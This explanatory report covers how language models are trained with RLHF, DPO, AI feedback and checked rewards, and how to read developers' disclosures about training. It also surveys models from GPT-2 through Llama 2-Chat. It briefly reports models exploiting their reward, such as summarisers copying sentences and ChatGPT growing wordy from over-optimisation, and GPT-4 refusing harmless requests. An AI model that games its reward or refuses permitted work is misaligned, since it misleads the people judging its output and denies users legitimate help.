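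More recent results don't clearly favor PPO or DPO either. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compared them on two models with 3 billion parameters each, averaging scores over eight kinds of task. PPO won by 4.94 to 4.70 on one model, and DPO won by 6.45 to 6.23 on the other. The models scored 4.84 and 6.33 before this training, so neither method changed the average much.

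The gap between training on fixed pairs and training on new answers is often larger. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues tested this at Meta on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025). In "online DPO", the current policy writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model picks the best and the worst, and the policy trains on that pair with the DPO loss. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following judged by GPT-4.

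| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 27.3% |
| DPO on fixed pairs | 53.2% |
| DPO, with the answer-writing model updated every 10 steps | 81.6% |
| Online DPO | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 75.2% |

The DPO runs share a loss function, so the improvement from 53.2% to 83.1% must come mainly from the new answers. The name "DPO" alone is not enough to classify a system, because online DPO is RL in the sense used here, and it is RLHF if the reward model was trained on people's choices.

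The advantage of training on new answers varies with the task. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models on school mathematics problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, a variant of GRPO solved 58.0% of the test problems, compared with 54.4% for SFT and 49.1% for DPO. On a harder mathematics test, the five methods Li compared scored within 0.54 points of one another. Li didn't run RL on the largest model, which had 7 billion parameters. Results on problems with checkable answers are also weak evidence of how well a method learns people's tastes.

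It is puzzling that training on new answers helps, since the reward model that scores them learned from the same comparisons that DPO could use directly. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved that under ideal assumptions the two approaches should produce the same policy. In their experiments on summaries, they used the DPO loss for both approaches, and training on new answers still gave better results.

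More prompts didn't explain it, since nearly tripling the number for online DPO hardly changed the result. Swamy and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. If so, learning a reward model first would be the easier problem, and RL would only have to search for policies that score well on it. Consistent with this, a reward model much smaller than the policy chose summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

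### Constitutional AI and its two kinds of judge

RL from AI feedback (RLAIF) follows the same steps as RLHF, except that a model, rather than people, compares the answers. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced a well-known version of it at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. That system used both human and AI feedback, though it is often described as having replaced human feedback.

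Training started from a model that Anthropic had already trained with RLHF on people's judgements of helpfulness. The researchers gave this model 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, about three quarters of them written by another model. For each prompt, the model wrote an answer, criticised it according to a written principle, and rewrote it. It did this four times per prompt, each time using a principle drawn at random from the 16 that made up the "constitution".

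The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on the rewritten answers and on ordinary helpful answers from the RLHF model. This phase was supervised fine-tuning because the new model only imitated text and received no rewards.

In the RL phase, the fine-tuned model first generated pairs of answers to the harmful prompts. A separate language model compared each pair using one of 16 principles, such as choosing the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. If it gave answer A a probability of 80% and answer B 20%, those figures became the label for the pair. Anthropic collected 182,831 of these comparisons for harmlessness.

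"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" combined comparisons that a model made for harmlessness with 135,296 that people made for helpfulness, and trained a single reward model on both sets. About 57% of the comparisons came from a model and 43% from people. The paper then used RL to train the fine-tuned model to score higher on this reward model.

People also compared the finished models in more than 18,000 judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, but these only measured how well the training had worked. Human ratings that a developer uses only for evaluation don't make a method RLHF.

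No person compared answers for harmlessness to produce this reward, which is a reason not to call the whole system RLHF. People did write the principles, which is one argument for the label, but they wrote them before the answers existed, so the principles are rules rather than judgements. The other arguments for the label are that Anthropic trained the reward model and ran RL exactly as in RLHF once the comparisons existed, and that a model also supplies the score during RL in ordinary RLHF.

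"RLAIF" alone is also incomplete, because it leaves out the human judgements of helpfulness. The most accurate description includes both human and AI feedback. This description applies to the models in the 2022 paper, but not necessarily to a particular version of Claude.

### Answer keys and rubrics

RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers, is easier to classify. According to Lambert's RLHF Book, the name comes from the 2024 work on Tülu 3, and DeepSeek's R1 later made the method famous. The checking program still needs some care, because simply comparing text would mark some correct answers wrong. Lanchantin and colleagues used one that treats 2/4, 1/2 and 0.5 as the same answer.

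Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is RL but not RLHF, because nobody needs to judge what the model writes, although people usually write the problems and the reference answers. A training run can use both verifiable rewards and reward-model scores, as in one of Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, which trained the model on mathematics and general instructions together. A description of such a run should give both rewards.

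The same researchers also used DPO on pairs of checked answers, one correct and one incorrect. No person had expressed a preference between the two. This is another reason not to assume that a system trained with DPO was trained on human preferences.

Developers use rubrics for tasks where a program can't check the answer but they can list what a good one should contain. Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. The rubric might give 5 points for naming the interaction between them, 3 for telling the user to ask a pharmacist and 2 for being easy to understand. A language model reads the answer, decides which criteria it meets and adds up the points. An answer that names the interaction and is easy to understand but doesn't mention a pharmacist gets 7 out of 10, and RL uses this score as the reward.

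Training in which a model grades answers against a rubric is a form of RLAIF. Even if doctors wrote the whole rubric, it isn't human feedback in the narrow sense, because they decided what to reward without seeing the answers. OpenAI Five's designers did much the same when they chose how many points each event in Dota 2 was worth. The developer may still reasonably say that the training reflects medical expertise.

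RL against a rubric grader's scores is RLHF if the developer trained the grader on people's scores for the model's answers, because the grader is then a reward model that also takes a rubric as input. To classify a rubric system, a reader therefore has to know how the developer made the grader as well as who wrote the rubric.

### Learning from a model that had RLHF

Distillation can pass on the effects of RLHF to a model that was never trained with it. In the supervised phase of Constitutional AI, for example, a fresh model learned to imitate two answers from Anthropic's RLHF model for each of 135,296 prompts. It presumably picked up some of the behavior that people had rewarded in the RLHF model.

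A model trained on the outputs of an RLHF model should not be called an RLHF model on that basis alone, because it imitated finished text and no reward affected its training at this stage. Calling it one would also make the term almost useless, since the web now contains so much text from RLHF chatbots that nearly every recent language model would qualify through its pretraining. It is more accurate to say that a developer trained the model on the outputs of an RLHF model, and to name that model if possible. This history still matters to anyone who wants to know where the new model's habits came from.

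### What the broad use is good for

Many researchers use "RLHF" for any training on preferences. Swamy and colleagues treat it as one of several names for the same final stage of training, along with "preference fine-tuning" and even "alignment". In his book, Lambert places RLHF within preference fine-tuning but says it dominates that stage.

The broad use of "RLHF" groups methods by their purpose, often the thing that matters, which is to make a model's answers more like the ones people prefer. Someone who wants to know whose preferences shaped a chatbot needs to ask about the labellers and their instructions, regardless of whether the developer used PPO or DPO. The two methods also share a mathematical objective. The broad category is useful for these discussions, though "preference-based fine-tuning" is a clearer name for it.

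Any part of the name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" can be inaccurate. Ivison and colleagues avoid "RLHF" for this reason, noting that the human part and the RL part "are not always present". Some of their own runs used PPO on preferences from synthetic datasets, and another used votes on StackExchange, a question-and-answer website. Those votes were human judgements of posts written by people, not of the model's answers.

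The narrow sense of "RLHF" is better for comparing the method with game-playing RL and for classifying particular systems. When a developer uses the term in its own document without describing the steps, it is safest to report only that the developer used it.

| Method | RL? | Who or what judges | RLHF in the narrow sense? | Accurate wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on highly rated answers | Only if repeated with the updated model's answers | People | Only if repeated | "Fine-tuned on model answers that people rated highly" |
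| Rejection sampling | Only if repeated with the updated model's answers | A reward model | Only if repeated, with a reward model trained on people's choices | "Fine-tuned on the answers a reward model scored highest", with the number of rounds |
| DPO on fixed pairs | No | People, a model or a program, before training | No | "Trained with DPO", with the source of the preferences |
| Online DPO | Yes | Usually a reward model | Yes, if the reward model learned from people's choices | "Trained with online DPO", with the source of the reward |
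| RLAIF | Yes | An AI model | No | "RL from AI feedback" |
| Constitutional AI (2022) | Yes, after a supervised phase | An AI model for harmlessness, people for helpfulness | In part | "RL on AI judgements of harmlessness and human judgements of helpfulness" |
| RLVR | Yes | A program | No | "RL with automatically checked answers" |
| RL with a rubric | Yes | A language model applying written criteria | No, unless the grader learned from people's scores | "RL scored by a model against a written rubric" |
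| Distillation from an RLHF model | No | Nobody, at this stage | No | "Trained on the outputs of a model that had RLHF" |

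## Finding and reading a developer's record of training

Whether a model counts as trained with RLHF can depend on who compared its answers, or on how many times the developer repeated rejection sampling. You can't tell by using the model, because a polite and helpful answer looks the same whether the model learned it from a reward model, from DPO or by imitation. Outsiders have to rely on what the developer wrote, and some documents are much better than others.

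### Which documents to trust

This table ranks documents by how well they usually answer questions about the reward, with the best at the top.

| Document | What it usually gives | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Technical paper on the named model | The training stages, the algorithm and the source of the reward | Changes in later versions |
| Released code and data | The exact calculation of the reward, and sometimes the human judgements | Whether the developer ran the same code on the released model |
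| System card | A few sentences on training | Who or what supplied the reward |
| Launch post | The name of the method | Most of the steps, and the amount of data |
| Developer documentation | A short label for each model | What the label means |
| Staff statements | Reasons for a choice | Which version the speaker has in mind |
| Press reports | The company's claim in brief | Anything the company didn't explain |

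The ranking applies only when the documents are about the same version of a model. OpenAI's launch post for ChatGPT is much shorter than the InstructGPT paper, but it is better evidence about ChatGPT because the paper is about other models.

Training code can show exactly what computed the reward, but few companies release it. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on how much they disclose, gives a point for code that lets outsiders train and run the model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed 13 companies, and only IBM earned that point. Under the rules in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the code doesn't have to match what the company used internally. Five of the companies released their models' weights, but weights are the result of training, and nobody can tell from them where the reward came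 from.

System cards are mostly about safety tests. Wan and colleagues complain that many companies' model cards and technical reports lack even basic facts, such as the model's size and architecture.

Staff often talk about a method in general. Karpathy's post on RLHF, for example, is useful for his views on the method, but it isn't evidence of how OpenAI trained a particular version of ChatGPT.

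A press report can point the reader to the original document. When Meta released its model Muse Spark in April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that, according to Meta's technical blog post, the company's reinforcement learning pipeline now delivered "smooth, predictable gains". This is reasonable evidence that Meta used RL, but it doesn't show what computed the reward, which the reader would next look for in the blog post.

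### Phrases that mislead

The phrase "reinforcement learning" is hardest to interpret in documents about recent models. In the system card for its reasoning model o3, OpenAI wrote that models of this series "are trained with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought". A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. The sentence doesn't include how OpenAI scored the model's output. A program could have checked the final answers, or a reward model could have rated them.

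According to the same card, the training data included information that "human trainers and researchers provide or generate". Those people may have written answers, ranked them or done something else. The phrase "human feedback" is more specific because it implies that people judged something, but it doesn't establish that the developer used RL. For text-davinci-002, for example, OpenAI reportedly used only fine-tuning on highly rated answers.

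Developers also describe a new model by comparing it with an older one. In the ChatGPT launch post, OpenAI wrote that it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with "slight differences in the data collection setup". A reader can therefore conclude that OpenAI trained both models with a reward model and PPO, but not that 40 contractors helped train ChatGPT or that they ranked answers to 33,000 prompts, because those figures describe the data collection for InstructGPT. If a developer says only that its methods were "similar", even the algorithm is uncertain, because replacing PPO with DPO would leave most of the recipe unchanged.

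Searching a document for a keyword is quick but can mislead. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models, cites the InstructGPT paper when it introduces the models' training, as an example of an approach Meta decided against. A reader who notices only the citation might conclude that Meta copied OpenAI's training method.

Searching Stanford CRFM's report on OpenAI for "RLHF" gives an even more misleading result. Below each question, the report prints a sample answer from an imaginary company. The sample answer on training stages lists RLHF as the third of five. OpenAI's own entry mentions only that it had scaled up RL, and the Index team gave that entry no point. Another sample answer includes "Humans do not create new data", although OpenAI's answer to that question mentions human trainers. Anyone who quotes a sample answer by mistake could therefore report the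 opposite of what OpenAI wrote.

### Missing statements and missing pages

A developer that doesn't mention RLHF may still have used it. OpenAI's entry on o3 is "Not disclosed" for the question about the objective of each training stage, but this doesn't mean that OpenAI trained o3 without human preferences.

In the 2024 edition of the Index, several companies stated that they had not used human labour to create training data. Such a denial is evidence against RLHF, but it isn't conclusive, because a company that hired nobody could still train a reward model on preferences that someone else had collected and published. Those preferences would probably be judgements of another model's answers, so the result wouldn't be RLHF in the narrow sense, but people's preferences would still have shaped the reward.

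Companies also stop disclosing information they once published. Wan and colleagues give the example of AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer that reported its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. A company can similarly drop a sentence about training methods when it rewrites its documentation for a new model.

Because developers can change their pages, it helps to save a copy of any page that supports a claim and to note the exact model name, the publication date and the date of the copy. If the page has changed, the Internet Archive may have an earlier version. Model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, have an edit history, so a reader can check whether a sentence was there at launch. A citation such as "according to the model card" is hard to check without a date, because the card may have had several versions.

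### Two official accounts of Llama 3

Meta's documents about Llama 3 seem to disagree. In the model card, Meta wrote that the tuned versions "use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning with human feedback (RLHF)". In the technical paper, Meta's researchers wrote that they used SFT, rejection sampling and DPO "as opposed to more complex reinforcement learning algorithms". They added that such algorithms tend to be less stable and harder to scale, and cited the InstructGPT paper and the paper that introduced PPO.

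The documents may differ because they describe different models. The card covers two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, which Meta released in April 2024. The paper came out in July and describes a later set that includes the 405-billion-parameter model. Meta released that set as Llama 3.1, although the paper's title uses the name "Llama 3".

The method may also have changed between the two releases. Meta's launch post for the April models, as commonly quoted, lists PPO alongside SFT, rejection sampling and DPO. If the quotation is accurate, "RLHF" was correct for the April models even in the narrow sense, and the July paper doesn't contradict it.

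But that wouldn't explain why the same sentence about SFT and RLHF also appears in descriptions of Llama 3.1. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and distributes models, has it on its page for an 8-billion-parameter version. The wording is identical to Meta's, so NVIDIA almost certainly copied it. The page shows that the label was still used for Llama 3.1, but it isn't independent evidence of how Meta trained the model.

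For Llama 3.1, the difference is probably mostly in vocabulary. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a reward model trained on people's preferences. Meta used it for rejection sampling, with 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and then trained Llama further with DPO. It did this in six rounds, collecting new preferences each time and using the latest models to write new answers.

This is RLHF in the broad sense, and the repeated rejection sampling means it can reasonably be called RLHF in the narrow sense too. The card's label is therefore defensible, but Llama 3.1 was not trained with PPO, as a reader might assume from the label.

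The paper's phrase "more complex reinforcement learning algorithms" is also ambiguous. It could mean that Meta avoided RL because RL is more complex, or that Meta regarded its own method as a simpler kind of RL. The six rounds are better evidence than either reading.

An accurate account would give both descriptions and then the classification:

Meta says in its model card for Llama 3.1 that it used RLHF on the model. In its technical paper, Meta describes six rounds of supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling and DPO, and says it chose these over more complex RL algorithms. Whether this counts as RLHF depends on whether repeated rejection sampling counts as RL.

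"Llama 3 used RLHF" and "Llama 3 used DPO instead of RLHF" each leave out part of the record. For the April models, the model card and the launch post are the sources to rely on, and the six rounds described in the paper should not be attributed to those models.

### How much companies disclose

Most developers give far less detail than Meta did in 2024. The third edition of the Transparency Index, from December 2025, scored companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to report on their main model as of May 2025. Seven did, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. The researchers compiled reports on another six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, from public documents, with help from an AI agent that searched for material they had missed.

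Two team members scored each indicator independently. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then object or supply more information, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

The average final score was 40.69 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. OpenAI scored 35. The paper lists Anthropic's score as 46 in one place and 43 in another, and its average for the middle group of companies fits 46 better.

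The total is a poor guide to training methods, since it also counts matters such as water use and protection for whistleblowers. These indicators are more relevant:

| Indicator | What the company has to disclose | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Model stages | Every stage of development | Shows whether there was an RL stage |
| Model objectives | What each stage was meant to achieve, or how it changed the model | May reveal the reward |
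| New human-generated data sources | The five largest sources | Shows whether the company paid people for data |
| Instructions for data generation | What it told those people to do | May separate writing answers from ranking them |
| Synthetic data purpose | Why it had models generate data | May reveal AI judges, or answers written for people to compare |
| Model dependencies | Any models it built this one from | Reveals distillation |

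About half of the companies disclosed their training stages and objectives, fewer than in earlier editions. Thirty-four of the 100 indicators, including all those in the table except model dependencies, cover the resources and methods used to build the model. IBM earned all 34 of these points, Mistral and Midjourney earned none, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three.

The researchers made the test harder by replacing 55 of the indicators and tightening others, so the fall in the average doesn't prove that companies became more secretive. They say that the indicators on training methods stayed largely the same, so the decline there is better evidence of secrecy, but it isn't conclusive because the set of companies changed and fewer took part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a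 report, down from 74% the year before.

A company could also earn both points for stages and objectives without saying enough to classify its model. The sample answer for objectives describes RLHF in one sentence as a stage that aligns the model's outputs "with human preference judgments". That could mean either PPO with a reward model or DPO on fixed pairs. The sample answer for synthetic data is more helpful because the imaginary company says that one of its models wrote answers for people to choose between.

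The Index is also out of date. It covers OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, so its scores don't measure what these companies disclosed about models they released in 2026.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to document some of what they don't publish. Its Annex XI lists what the technical documentation for a general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind chatbots, must contain. In Prighter's *Annex XI*, a copy of the legal text, the list includes "training methodologies and techniques", the main design choices and the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". The last item is the closest to a description of the reward. For InstructGPT, a full entry would presumably have to mention the reward model and the rankings used to train it.

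Developers can use a voluntary code to show that they comply. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) includes a Model Documentation Form for them to fill in. In the version offered by the compliance company Dastra, developers must give "a general description of the main steps or stages involved" in training. The form requires little detail. In another copy, IBF Solutions' *Model Documentation Form*, the recommended length for describing the model's architecture is 20 words. A developer might write only that it trained the model on human preferences, without saying whether it used RL.

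The public has no right to see these answers. The EU's AI Office and national authorities can request the Annex XI documentation. Companies that build products on the model can also request information, as The Decoder notes, but their list, in Annex XII, is shorter and mostly covers using the model in their own systems. Tick boxes beside each item on the form show who is entitled to it.

The code encourages companies to consider publishing some of this documentation, but doesn't require it. Seven of the 13 companies in the Index had signed the whole code by the time Wan and colleagues finished their paper. xAI had signed part of it, and Meta hadn't signed any of it. The duties took effect in August 2025, and penalties were to follow a year later, so the Index came too early to measure their full effect.

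The Act does require one public document, a summary of the content that a developer used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* says the summary should list the main data collections and describe the other sources in prose. The summary may help a reader find out where a company got its data, but it doesn't have to explain how the developer used each dataset. It could therefore mention human preference data without revealing whether the developer used it for a reward model, for DPO or only to choose examples for fine-tuning.

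## Language models from 2019 to 2024: which used RLHF

For most well-known language models of 2019 to 2024, the developer described the training in a paper or launch post. Companies have since replaced the models behind the names ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and changed how they train them, so a finding about ChatGPT in 2022 doesn't carry over to ChatGPT in 2026.

### The first models to learn from people's choices

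OpenAI applied RLHF to a pretrained language model in 2019, two years after the Atari experiments. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and trained it separately for several tasks. These included continuing a passage from a book, either cheerfully or with vivid physical description, and summarising news articles or Reddit posts.

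For each prompt, workers from Scale AI read four attempts and picked the best. The reward model learned to predict these picks with a four-way version of the Bradley-Terry formula. If it scores one attempt 1 and the other three 0, it predicts about a 48% chance that a labeller will pick the first. PPO then trained the policy on these scores, with a KL penalty. This was RLHF in the narrow sense, except in some test runs where a program that classified product reviews replaced the labellers.

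For the style tasks, 5,000 human choices were enough training data. People preferred the trained model's continuations to the untrained model's 86% to 88% of the time. The summarization models were trained on 60,000 choices but did worse, because they learned to copy whole sentences from the text. Labellers preferred their summaries to ones written by people, but not to the first three sentences of the article. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy. On Reddit summaries, labellers also agreed with the researchers' choices only 46% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time.

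This project's researchers mention an earlier translation system, from 2018, that also used people's evaluations of text as a reward. Another team was training a summariser in a similar way at the same time as this project.

The original GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020, was not trained with RLHF. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI tested the 175-billion-parameter model "without any gradient updates or fine-tuning". The paper's "few-shot demonstrations" are worked examples placed in the prompt, and they don't change the model's weights. OpenAI later fine-tuned GPT-3 in several ways, and Ouyang and colleagues used RLHF on it to make InstructGPT.

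OpenAI returned to summaries in September 2020 with better-supervised labellers. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave them detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and commented regularly on their work. The labellers now agreed with the researchers 77% of the time when choosing between two summaries. The researchers trained the models using a reward model and PPO, so this was also RLHF.

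The result persuaded many people that RLHF was worth using. In 61% of comparisons, labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to those written by the Reddit posters. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate the posters' summaries. Part of the improvement came from the RLHF models' longer summaries. After a correction for length, labellers still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to the posters' about 65% of the time, down from about 70%.

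Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 of the comparisons. Huang and colleagues, who later rebuilt the project, trained on about 93,000. The public dataset may have grown, or the two teams may have counted differently. Some pairs included a summary written by the Reddit poster, so the labellers weren't always judging only model outputs.

### Human judgements without reinforcement learning

OpenAI's WebGPT, from December 2021, answers questions by using a text-only web browser. It reads a page, issues a command such as a search or a click, and repeats until it has enough quotations to write an answer with references. The main WebGPT models were not trained with RLHF in the narrow sense, although the paper's title includes the words "human feedback".

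For *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using a web browser and about 21,500 comparisons between model-written answers. They trained versions of GPT-3 to imitate the demonstrations and fitted a reward model to about 16,000 of the comparisons. These first two steps closely resemble InstructGPT's.

The WebGPT researchers then used PPO, an RL algorithm, to train the imitation model against the reward model. They also tried having the unchanged imitation model answer each question up to 64 times and keeping the answer the reward model scored highest. People preferred the RL model to the plain imitation model 58% of the time, and the best of 64 answers 68% of the time. RL added little when combined with this selection, so they left it out of the three models they evaluated as WebGPT. They think selection may have worked better partly because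 the model can visit many more websites in 64 attempts, and the reward model can then compare what it found.

OpenAI trained the main WebGPT models by imitation and used a reward model, fitted to people's choices, to pick their answers. It trained a separate version with RLHF. Nakano and colleagues call the selection of answers "rejection sampling", which can be confusing because Meta uses that term for training a model on its own selected answers. WebGPT's selection doesn't change the model's weights, so it is best-of-n sampling.

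Google fine-tuned LaMDA, its dialogue model of January 2022, without RL, as the paper's section on fine-tuning shows. The model is even easier to mistake for an RLHF model because Google trained it on tens of thousands of human judgements of its replies and described the safety work as a way of aligning AI with human values.

Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers hold 6,400 conversations with LaMDA. Other crowdworkers then marked whether each reply was sensible, specific and interesting. For example, "Me too" is a sensible reply to "I love Eurovision", but it isn't specific, because it would suit almost any remark. Replies from a further 8,000 conversations were judged against Google's safety objectives.

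Google trained LaMDA to predict these ratings. When a user writes something, the model produces several candidate replies, predicts the ratings for each and discards any whose predicted safety is too low. It ranks the rest by

3 · P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

Suppose one reply has probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, and another has 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5. The first scores 3.1 and the second 3.7, so the user sees the second. The scores affect which reply the user sees, but they aren't used to train the model to write similar replies.

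In training LaMDA's replies, Google used the predicted ratings only to filter 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pretraining data down to 800,000. LaMDA then learned to imitate the remaining dialogue, which it hadn't written itself. To make the model more factual, Google also had crowdworkers look up its claims and rewrite its replies, then trained it to imitate their searches and corrections.

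Each of these steps is either supervised fine-tuning or selection when the model answers. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) also says that LaMDA uses "supervised learning and ranking rather than reinforcement learning".

### The assistants of 2022

Glaese and colleagues describe Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot whose raters did much the same work as LaMDA's. DeepMind wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, such as a ban on offering financial advice. A rater would see one rule, try to get Sparrow to break it, and then mark whether it had. In another task, raters chose the best of several possible replies.

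To train Sparrow, DeepMind built one reward model to predict broken rules and others to predict people's preferences. It used both kinds of score as the reward for RL, which makes Sparrow an RLHF system. As with Constitutional AI, people wrote the rules in advance, but for Sparrow people also judged whether replies had broken them. The RL algorithm was A2C, a relative of the policy gradient with a learned baseline, rather than PPO. When people tried to make Sparrow break a rule, it did so in 8% of conversations.

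Anthropic published its own RLHF assistant in April 2022. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report that they updated the reward model and the policy about once a week, using fresh human judgements. In the later paper on Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues explain that crowdworkers had compared pairs of replies for helpfulness and, separately, for harmlessness. Anthropic used RLHF to train some models on the helpfulness judgements alone and others on both kinds.

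ChatGPT followed in November 2022. OpenAI wrote in its launch post that it had started from a model in the GPT-3.5 series. For the imitation stage, it converted the InstructGPT data into dialogues and mixed them with its trainers' conversations.

To collect comparisons, OpenAI took conversations between its trainers and the chatbot, picked a chatbot message at random, and generated several alternatives. The trainers ranked these, and OpenAI then used the rankings to train reward models and fine-tuned the chatbot against them with PPO, as it had with InstructGPT. It repeated the process several times. As described, the process meets every part of the narrow definition, although OpenAI did not say how many trainers or comparisons it used.

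OpenAI also said that ChatGPT was often too wordy, which it attributed partly to over-optimisation and partly to its trainers, who preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. OpenAI invited users to rate the launch version's replies, but those ratings came too late to have trained that version, so they aren't the human feedback that the post describes.

### GPT-4 and its additional reward

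Near the start of *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI states that it fine-tuned GPT-4 with RLHF but is withholding further details of the data and training method, citing competition and safety. Later parts of the report give more information about the training.

In the report's section on risks, OpenAI found that after RLHF its models could still give harmful advice and could also refuse harmless requests. It blamed some of this on instructions to labellers that weren't specific enough. The mention of labellers confirms that people supplied judgements for the reward model.

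To correct the behaviour, OpenAI added a reward from GPT-4 itself. A GPT-4 classifier used a rubric written by people to classify the new model's replies. In one example, the categories were a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in an undesired style such as rambling, disallowed content, and a safe answer. Training rewarded the model for refusing in the desired style when a prompt asked for something harmful, and for not refusing when a prompt was safe to answer. For instance, an early version of GPT-4 declined to say where to find cheap cigarettes, while a later one suggested discount shops and warned about smoking.

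As of March 2023, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with RLHF and added reinforcement learning from AI feedback on safety-related prompts, with an AI model judging responses against a written rubric. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. That improvement can't all be attributed to the AI feedback, because OpenAI had also added example answers and more safety prompts.

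OpenAI's "GPT-4 Technical Report" uses the name "GPT-4" for both the pretrained base model and the version trained further with RLHF. The two did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, so GPT-4's exam results are poor evidence of what RLHF contributes. The RLHF version did much better on a test of common misconceptions.

### A million comparisons for Llama 2-Chat

Meta disclosed far more about Llama 2-Chat, which it released in July 2023. Meta used RLHF to train the chat models, but the models called simply "Llama 2" were only pretrained.

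Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, report that Meta collected 1,418,091 human comparisons, about 22 times as many as OpenAI had released for summaries. An annotator wrote a prompt, read replies from two versions of the model, chose one and marked how much better it was. Meta built this last judgement into the loss for the reward model:

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected − m)

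The margin m is larger when the annotator saw a bigger difference between the two replies. Suppose the preferred reply scores 1 point more than the other. With no margin, as in the InstructGPT formula, the loss is 0.31, but with a margin of 1 it is 0.69, so training pushes the scores further apart.

Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety because the two aims can conflict. For example, clear instructions for making a bomb would be helpful in a narrow sense but unsafe. The helpfulness model gave the annotators' preferred reply the higher score 80.7% of the time when they had rated it significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time when they saw almost no difference.

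Meta combined comparisons of Llama's own replies with public datasets, including the harmlessness comparisons that Anthropic had collected for its assistant. The crowdworkers who judged Anthropic's models therefore had a small influence on Meta's. Touvron and colleagues acknowledge that they wanted to learn what people thought of Llama 2-Chat's outputs in particular, but they saw no harm from the extra data and kept it.

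Meta trained five successive versions of Llama 2-Chat with RLHF. Through the fourth version, it used only rejection sampling, which it ran only on the 70-billion-parameter model. The third version learned only from the second version's replies and got worse at writing rhymes, so Meta began to include the best replies from all earlier versions. After the fourth version, Meta applied PPO to the model that rejection sampling had produced.

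Llama 2-Chat counts as trained with RLHF because Meta used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, whether or not rejection sampling also counts as reinforcement learning. The classification is less clear for the smaller Llama 2-Chat models, which learned partly by distillation, because Meta fine-tuned them on replies selected from the 70-billion-parameter model. A year later, Meta dropped PPO for Llama 3.1, so the classification doesn't extend to that model.

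### Chatbots that learned from other models

Academic researchers built the chatbots Alpaca and Vicuna in early 2023 on Meta's original Llama models. By the usual accounts, both learned only by imitation, although people often assume they had RLHF because they converse well. Stanford's Alpaca imitated about 52,000 answers that an OpenAI model had generated, and Vicuna imitated about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. These figures are worth checking against the developers' own pages. If the accounts are right, nobody judged either model's answers during training, and any effect of RLHF came indirectly through OpenAI's models.

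Zephyr, from October 2023, learned from preferences based on GPT-4's scores rather than human judgments. Its paper is *Zephyr: Direct Distillation of LM Alignment* (2023), and *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), which follows Zephyr's setup, describes the training data. The dataset, UltraFeedback, contained about 64,000 instructions, each with four answers written by various language models and scored by GPT-4. For each instruction, Zephyr's developers used the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and picked one of the other three at random as the rejected one. They then trained on these pairs with DPO.

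Zephyr therefore meets no part of the narrow definition. DPO on fixed pairs is not RL, GPT-4 judged the answers, and other models wrote them. People had presumably shaped GPT-4's judgments through RLHF, but that feedback counts toward GPT-4's classification, not Zephyr's.

### Claude, Bard and Gemini

Anthropic released the first Claude models in March 2023. Writers often describe them as trained with both RLHF and Constitutional AI. Anthropic's research papers support this description but don't confirm it, because the models in them were assistants built for research. Confirming it would require a document about the particular Claude version.

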